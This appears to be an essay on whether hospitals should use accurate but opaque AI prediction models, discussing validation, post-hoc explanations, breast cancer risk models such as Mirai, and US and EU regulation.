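Explanations have not reliably helped clinicians reject wrong predictions, and they are even less useful when clinicians cannot see the signal the model uses. A hospital may therefore have to decide whether to use a model that predicts well for reasons nobody knows. Much of the disagreement is about how much a hospital can conclude from the model's good results on past patients.

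### The case for putting tested accuracy first

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should not insist on explanations from models that have proved accurate. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the relevant causes well, but doctors often lack that kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it helps.

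Treatments based on plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. Doctors gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants because of a theory about how the drugs act, but this treatment also failed. In a trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not.

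London concludes that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk, and calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice". But London would require more than a high score before a model is used. London says developers should state what the model is for, as drug developers do, and test it for that use on several sets of patients. They should also look for the conditions in which it fails, compare it with usual care in a prospective trial, and keep checking it afterwards.

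### Asthma and pneumonia

One example seems to count against using a prediction without a known mechanism. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

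London replies that the network was right about patients who receive usual care, and that its predictions were misleading only as a guide to how much care each patient needed. On this reading, the lesson is to use a model only for questions that can be answered from its data.

A risk score can correctly predict deaths under current care and still be dangerous to use in deciding who gets that care. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care and 5% die with it, compared with 10% of other pneumonia patients. If the hospital already gives intensive care to those with asthma, its records show only the 5%, so a low risk score for them looks accurate when tested. If the hospital then used the scores to send low-risk patients home, the death rate among those with asthma would rise towards 20%. A trial would detect this only after patients had been harmed,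 but someone who could read the model might notice the problem beforehand.

But the reader would have to know that asthma is dangerous. When a model uses a hidden signal, doctors have no such knowledge to compare it with. They can still ask how treatment affected the outcomes in the training data, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

### Trust based on reliability

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time, a view they call *computational reliabilism*. Evidence of reliability includes checks against known answers and real data, tests of whether the results depend on arbitrary modelling choices, the past successes and failures of similar systems, and expert judgement.

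Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency can replace this evidence, because users also need a reason to trust the program that explains the model. Some heatmaps, for example, barely changed when researchers randomised a network's weights. Durán and Jongsma still count transparency as one useful sign of reliability.

A model's reliability also depends on where it is used. Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A doctor therefore needs evidence that a model is reliable for patients like the one being treated.

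Even then, Durán and Jongsma argue, the doctor is justified only in believing the result, and not yet in acting on it. Suppose a model predicts that a premature baby will develop a serious infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and both want to keep the baby safe. If *p* is the chance of infection, *B* the benefit of treating an infected baby early and *H* the harm of treating a healthy one, early treatment is worthwhile when

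p × B > (1 − p) × H

The model supplies *p*, but the doctor and the parents must judge *B* and *H*. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this argument compelling but still see reasons for fear. They focus on the same gap between belief and action.

### What validation can miss

One objection is that validation covers only the conditions tested. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) describe a Google system that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy after training on sharp, well-lit and centred photographs. In clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off-centre, so the system often could not read them, and it became a burden to the nurses.

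The comparison with aspirin is weak in one respect. A drug that works in a trial will usually work in similar patients at another hospital, but a model's result can change with the lighting or the camera even when the patients are similar.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers from both sides of the debate. They argue that models fail in new clinics because of poor training data and testing, which developers can disclose without explaining any single prediction. They add that explainable models can fail in new clinics too.

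The reply works for differences that people know to test, such as lighting. A known mechanism helps people identify others. If a retinal model relies on the brightness of a ring around the optic disc, a hospital can tell in advance that a camera with different colour processing might make the model less accurate. If nobody knows the mechanism, the hospital has to test the model again with each new camera and keep monitoring the results.

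A hospital can look for hidden bias without knowing the mechanism behind a model's predictions. It can compare error rates between groups of patients, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did for underdiagnosis. But it can compare only the groups its records identify.

Biased labels can also hide a model's errors. If doctors have missed a disease more often in poorer patients, a model that misses the same cases will appear accurate in every group. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *"Just" accuracy?* that testing performance across groups is not enough. Blackman and Veerapen note that explaining the model would not correct the labels either. Correcting them requires a better measure of which patients actually had the disease.

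### When a doctor disagrees with the model

If a model classifies a retina that looks healthy as diseased, and nobody knows why, the doctor cannot ask for reasons and weigh them, as they could with a colleague who disagreed.

The doctor can still use the model's track record if it includes cases where the model and doctors disagreed. Suppose the model is right for 92% of patients and doctors are right for 88%, and they give different yes-or-no answers for 10%. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the model alone is right for 7% of patients and the doctor alone for 3%, because these shares must add up to 10% and differ by 4 percentage points. The model is therefore right in 70% of disagreements, which is a good reason to order another test but not to ignore the doctor.

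Blackman and Veerapen compare a model that makes predictions without a known mechanism to clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet doctors use them and depart from them when a patient's circumstances require it. Blackman and Veerapen reject the more common comparison with MRI scanners because radiologists understand the physics of MRI.

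In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) make the more practical objection that accuracy helps patients only if doctors respond well to the results. People often reject algorithms that they find opaque or have seen make a mistake. If an opaque model detects 90 of 100 cancers that doctors would otherwise miss, but doctors act on only half of its warnings, 45 patients benefit. If an interpretable model detects only 80 but doctors act on 70% of its warnings, 56 benefit. The paper concludes that always preferring the more accurate model could itself be a lethal prejudice.

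Experiments are needed to show whether doctors would respond this way. In experiments on clinicians, explanations often made people follow wrong advice as well as right advice. Most of those experiments tested explanations added to an opaque model, so they do not show how doctors would use a readable one. A prospective trial of the kind London recommends would measure the doctors' responses along with the model's accuracy.

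A readable model may also lose little accuracy, as Rudin argues. Blackman and Veerapen object that readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true, but the two could be equally accurate. The objection is also weak evidence about the models developers train from limited data, because restricting a model can prevent overfitting.

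### What patients are owed

Some critics argue that patients cannot give informed consent if nobody can explain a prediction to them. Blackman and Veerapen reply that consent has never required knowing the mechanism, only understanding the likely benefits and harms. Doctors often treat illnesses of unknown cause, and by one estimate up to two-thirds of patients receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom.

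Durán and Jongsma think a system that recommends only one treatment threatens a patient's choice more than opacity does. If the system ranks treatments by how long they extend life, its recommendation may not suit a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. Listing several options with their risks would solve this, even if the ranking remained opaque.

A patient may still want to know the reason for a frightening result. The doctor can explain that software estimated the risk from the image and that nobody knows which feature it used. The doctor can also say how often the software has been right for similar people and which test could confirm the result. This helps the patient decide what to do next, and it avoids presenting a heatmap as a reason.

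The argument for requiring reasons is more persuasive when a model helps decide who receives a scarce treatment, such as the donated livers that Rueda and colleagues discuss. Many countries give priority to the patients most likely to die soon, using a formula with three blood measurements. The United Kingdom uses 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, but their effects simply add up, so people can still see how much each one counts. Neural networks may predict the success of a transplant more accurately, but they do not show how much each variable counts. Even if developers leave out ethnicity and place of residence, a combination of other variables may stand in for them.

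A patient who is refused a liver may die, and Rueda and colleagues argue that fairness requires a procedure the patient can inspect and challenge. A counterargument is that inaccurate predictions also cause deaths, because a badly matched liver may fail when it could have saved someone else. Members of the public seem to agree. In citizens' juries that Rueda and colleagues cite, most jurors preferred accuracy to explainability for kidney transplants, but preferred explainability in criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues do not think public opinion settles the question, but they accept that opaque models may sometimes be justified.

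They also distinguish rationing from setting an order. Using an opaque model to decide who gets a hospital bed first, when everyone on the list will eventually get one, is less troubling than using it to decide who gets no bed.

### Are explanations added afterwards better than none?

Post-hoc explanations leave the accurate model unchanged, but Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to create trust, provide transparency or reduce bias when doctors make decisions about individual patients. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, explanations are better suited to auditing and monitoring a system for flaws.

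Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) say in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that these methods give users "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how a model works. The explanation comes from a second function fitted to the model's outputs, and that function may have little to do with how the model produced them. The explanation can change when a few pixels change, and it can mislead people investigating a mistake.

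Babic and colleagues object to some uses of explanations, but they accept using them to generate hypotheses, because researchers will test those hypotheses later. For allocating scarce resources such as dialysis machines, they would give up some accuracy for a model that is readable from the start.

In their 2025 defence of post-hoc explanations, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's calculations. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors' own explanations do not always match how they reached a judgement. A good explanation can help a user predict how changing the input would change the output. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at this.

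They also suggest ways to reduce the risks, such as making doctors record their own judgement before seeing the model's. They support combining post-hoc explanations with what Theunissen and Browning call *institutional explanations*, which give users information about who built a system, why, how they tested it and who is responsible for keeping it accurate.

This defence shows that approximate explanations can be useful, but its best medical evidence is the study by Senoner and colleagues, in which heatmaps did not help radiologists overrule wrong predictions. It is also less convincing for images than for patient records, a difference that Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, even though they defend explainable AI. A doctor can judge whether a high glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction, but a highlighted area of an image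 shows only where the model's evidence is.

Cinà and colleagues suggest using explanations to reject clinically implausible models before an expensive trial. This could save time for familiar diseases, but it could also eliminate a model that had found something new. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that people can wrongly dismiss a model because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. When a model may be using a signal that experts cannot see, a strange explanation is a reason to investigate further.

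### What a positive result means

Suppose a model screens 10,000 people for a disease that affects 1% of them. It detects 90% of the people who are sick (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who are healthy (its specificity).

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

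Only 90 of the 1,080 people with positive results (8.3%) have the disease. A positive result therefore justifies a further test but not treatment, while a negative result lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, half of the same model's positive results would be correct. Knowing the mechanism would not provide any of these figures. A doctor who knew that the model measured a real sign of the disease might even trust a positive result too much.

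But the 8.3% is an average, and knowing the mechanism can help identify patients whom that average does not fit. Suppose the model relies on a dark ring around the optic disc, and a harmless crescent of pigment can look similar. One person in ten has a crescent, whether or not they have the disease.

| | True positives | False positives | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
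| With a crescent | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Without a crescent | 81 | 490 | 14.2% |
| Everyone | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |

A positive result means much less for someone with a crescent. Validation could have revealed this without a known mechanism, but only if someone had thought to test people with crescents separately.

The mechanism also affects how to interpret a second test. If another test with the same sensitivity and specificity makes its errors independently, a second positive result raises the chance of disease from 8.3% to 45%. If both tests respond to the same dark ring, the second result may barely change that chance. Researchers can measure this overlap by giving both tests to the same patients, but they can anticipate it if they know what each test detects.

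### Predicting breast cancer from a mammogram

These arguments all apply to models that predict future breast cancer. Mirai, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital, uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years, even when radiologists see no cancer in the image. Its developers trained it to give consistent predictions across different mammography machines, to reduce its reliance on features specific to a scanner.

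In *Multi-Institutional Validation of a Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* (2022), Yala, Mikhael and colleagues tested Mirai on 62,185 patients at seven hospitals in five countries. Its concordance index, a measure similar to the AUC that also accounts for when each cancer appeared, ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. This is good evidence that the signal is not peculiar to one hospital. But the study used existing records, so it did not show whether women live longer when doctors act on the score.

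Researchers know part of what Mirai responds to. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly et al., 2024) describes a simpler model that uses Mirai's internal values to measure differences between the left and right breasts. Its one-year AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and its five-year AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.71. The two models' scores correlated at about 0.7, so asymmetry seems to account for much, but not all, of Mirai's prediction.

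Both models did better over one year than over five, which suggests that they sometimes detect a tumour that is already there. A single risk score does not distinguish a woman with a small hidden tumour from one whose breast tissue makes cancer more likely. The first needs a scan that can find the tumour now, while the second may benefit from years of extra screening or preventive drugs.

In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Clairity Breast, a commercial model, to predict five-year risk from a mammogram alone. The company behind it was founded by Connie Lehman, a radiologist who had worked on Mirai. The FDA used its De Novo route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The company had to provide reasonable assurance that the device was safe and effective for its stated use, but the law did not require it to identify the mechanism. Later products of the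 same kind can use the 510(k) route if they show that they are substantially equivalent to an authorised device. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that this route usually involved no clinical trial.

Results presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting covered about 245,000 mammograms. Of the women Clairity's model rated high-risk, 5.9% developed cancer within five years, compared with 1.3% of those it rated average-risk. The score therefore separates the groups well, but about 94% of the high-risk women did not develop cancer in that time.

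A clinician can respond to a high score by checking the woman's family history and other risk factors, offering an MRI scan, or discussing drugs that lower the risk. The evidence is best for MRI. In a Swedish trial reported by Salim and colleagues in 2024, a different AI model selected women for MRI after a normal mammogram. The first 559 scans found 36 cancers, or 64 per 1,000. An earlier Dutch trial, which selected women with extremely dense breasts, found about 16 per 1,000. The Swedish result supports using an image score to choose who gets a scan, but it does not show that the extra scans save lives.

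Preventive drugs are harder to justify from the image alone. Trials of these drugs mostly selected women by age, family history and earlier biopsies, so women with a high image score might benefit more or less than the women in those trials. A new trial or a known mechanism could help justify using the drugs, but only a trial would measure the benefit.

If a hospital does not have enough MRI appointments for every woman with a high score, it is using the model to ration scans. The fairness argument then applies, and the hospital should at least publish its cut-off, compare error rates between groups and let women challenge a refusal.

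### What the law requires

In the US, section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since December 2016, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, even if clinicians can review that basis. It needs the evidence the FDA usually requires, either of safety and effectiveness or of equivalence to an existing device.

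The European Union's AI Act treats most diagnostic imaging software as high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately, with instructions that state their accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can override the system and are aware of automation bias. Neither article requires a known biological mechanism. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028. The consolidated text gives the date in force.

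Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, including the AI system's role in them. This right covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage but not diagnostic imaging in general. The Act set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. For such decisions, Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision, but Blackman and Veerapen note that recitals are not binding. They conclude that European law rules out opaque systems that decide by themselves, but not those that a clinician uses alongside other evidence.

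Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make that conclusion less certain. In December 2023, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital that follows a risk score almost automatically. In February 2025, the court ruled that people must receive an understandable account of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that the account could describe how different data would have changed the result, which resembles a counterfactual explanation.

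### The evidence each use needs

Triage that only changes the order in which radiologists read images requires the least evidence. The hospital needs to know how many urgent cases the model misses, how long those patients then wait, and whether performance holds on its own scanners. It does not need to know the mechanism if a radiologist still reads every image promptly. If a low score means that nobody looks at the image, the model is making a diagnosis, and the hospital needs the evidence it would require for a diagnostic tool.

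Risk prediction also requires *calibration*, which means that predicted risks match actual rates. For example, about 3 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 3% should develop the disease. Developers have to check whether past treatment lowered the recorded risk of some patients, as intensive care did for those with asthma. They also need a trial showing that people do better when doctors act on the score. Knowing the mechanism would help them choose which treatment to test.

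A diagnostic model has to be compared with usual care, using a reference test that does not depend on the image. The comparison should include people with conditions that resemble the disease. Since doctors cannot check a hidden signal by eye, a positive result should be followed by an independent test where one exists, such as a blood test when a photograph of the eye suggests low haemoglobin. Without such a test, the evidence for the model has to be much stronger, because nobody could catch its mistakes.

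In scientific discovery, an accurate prediction shows only that there may be something to find. Researchers then have to identify the feature, measure it in new patients, as Delavari and colleagues did, and use studies of patients or tissue to find out why it is associated with the disease.
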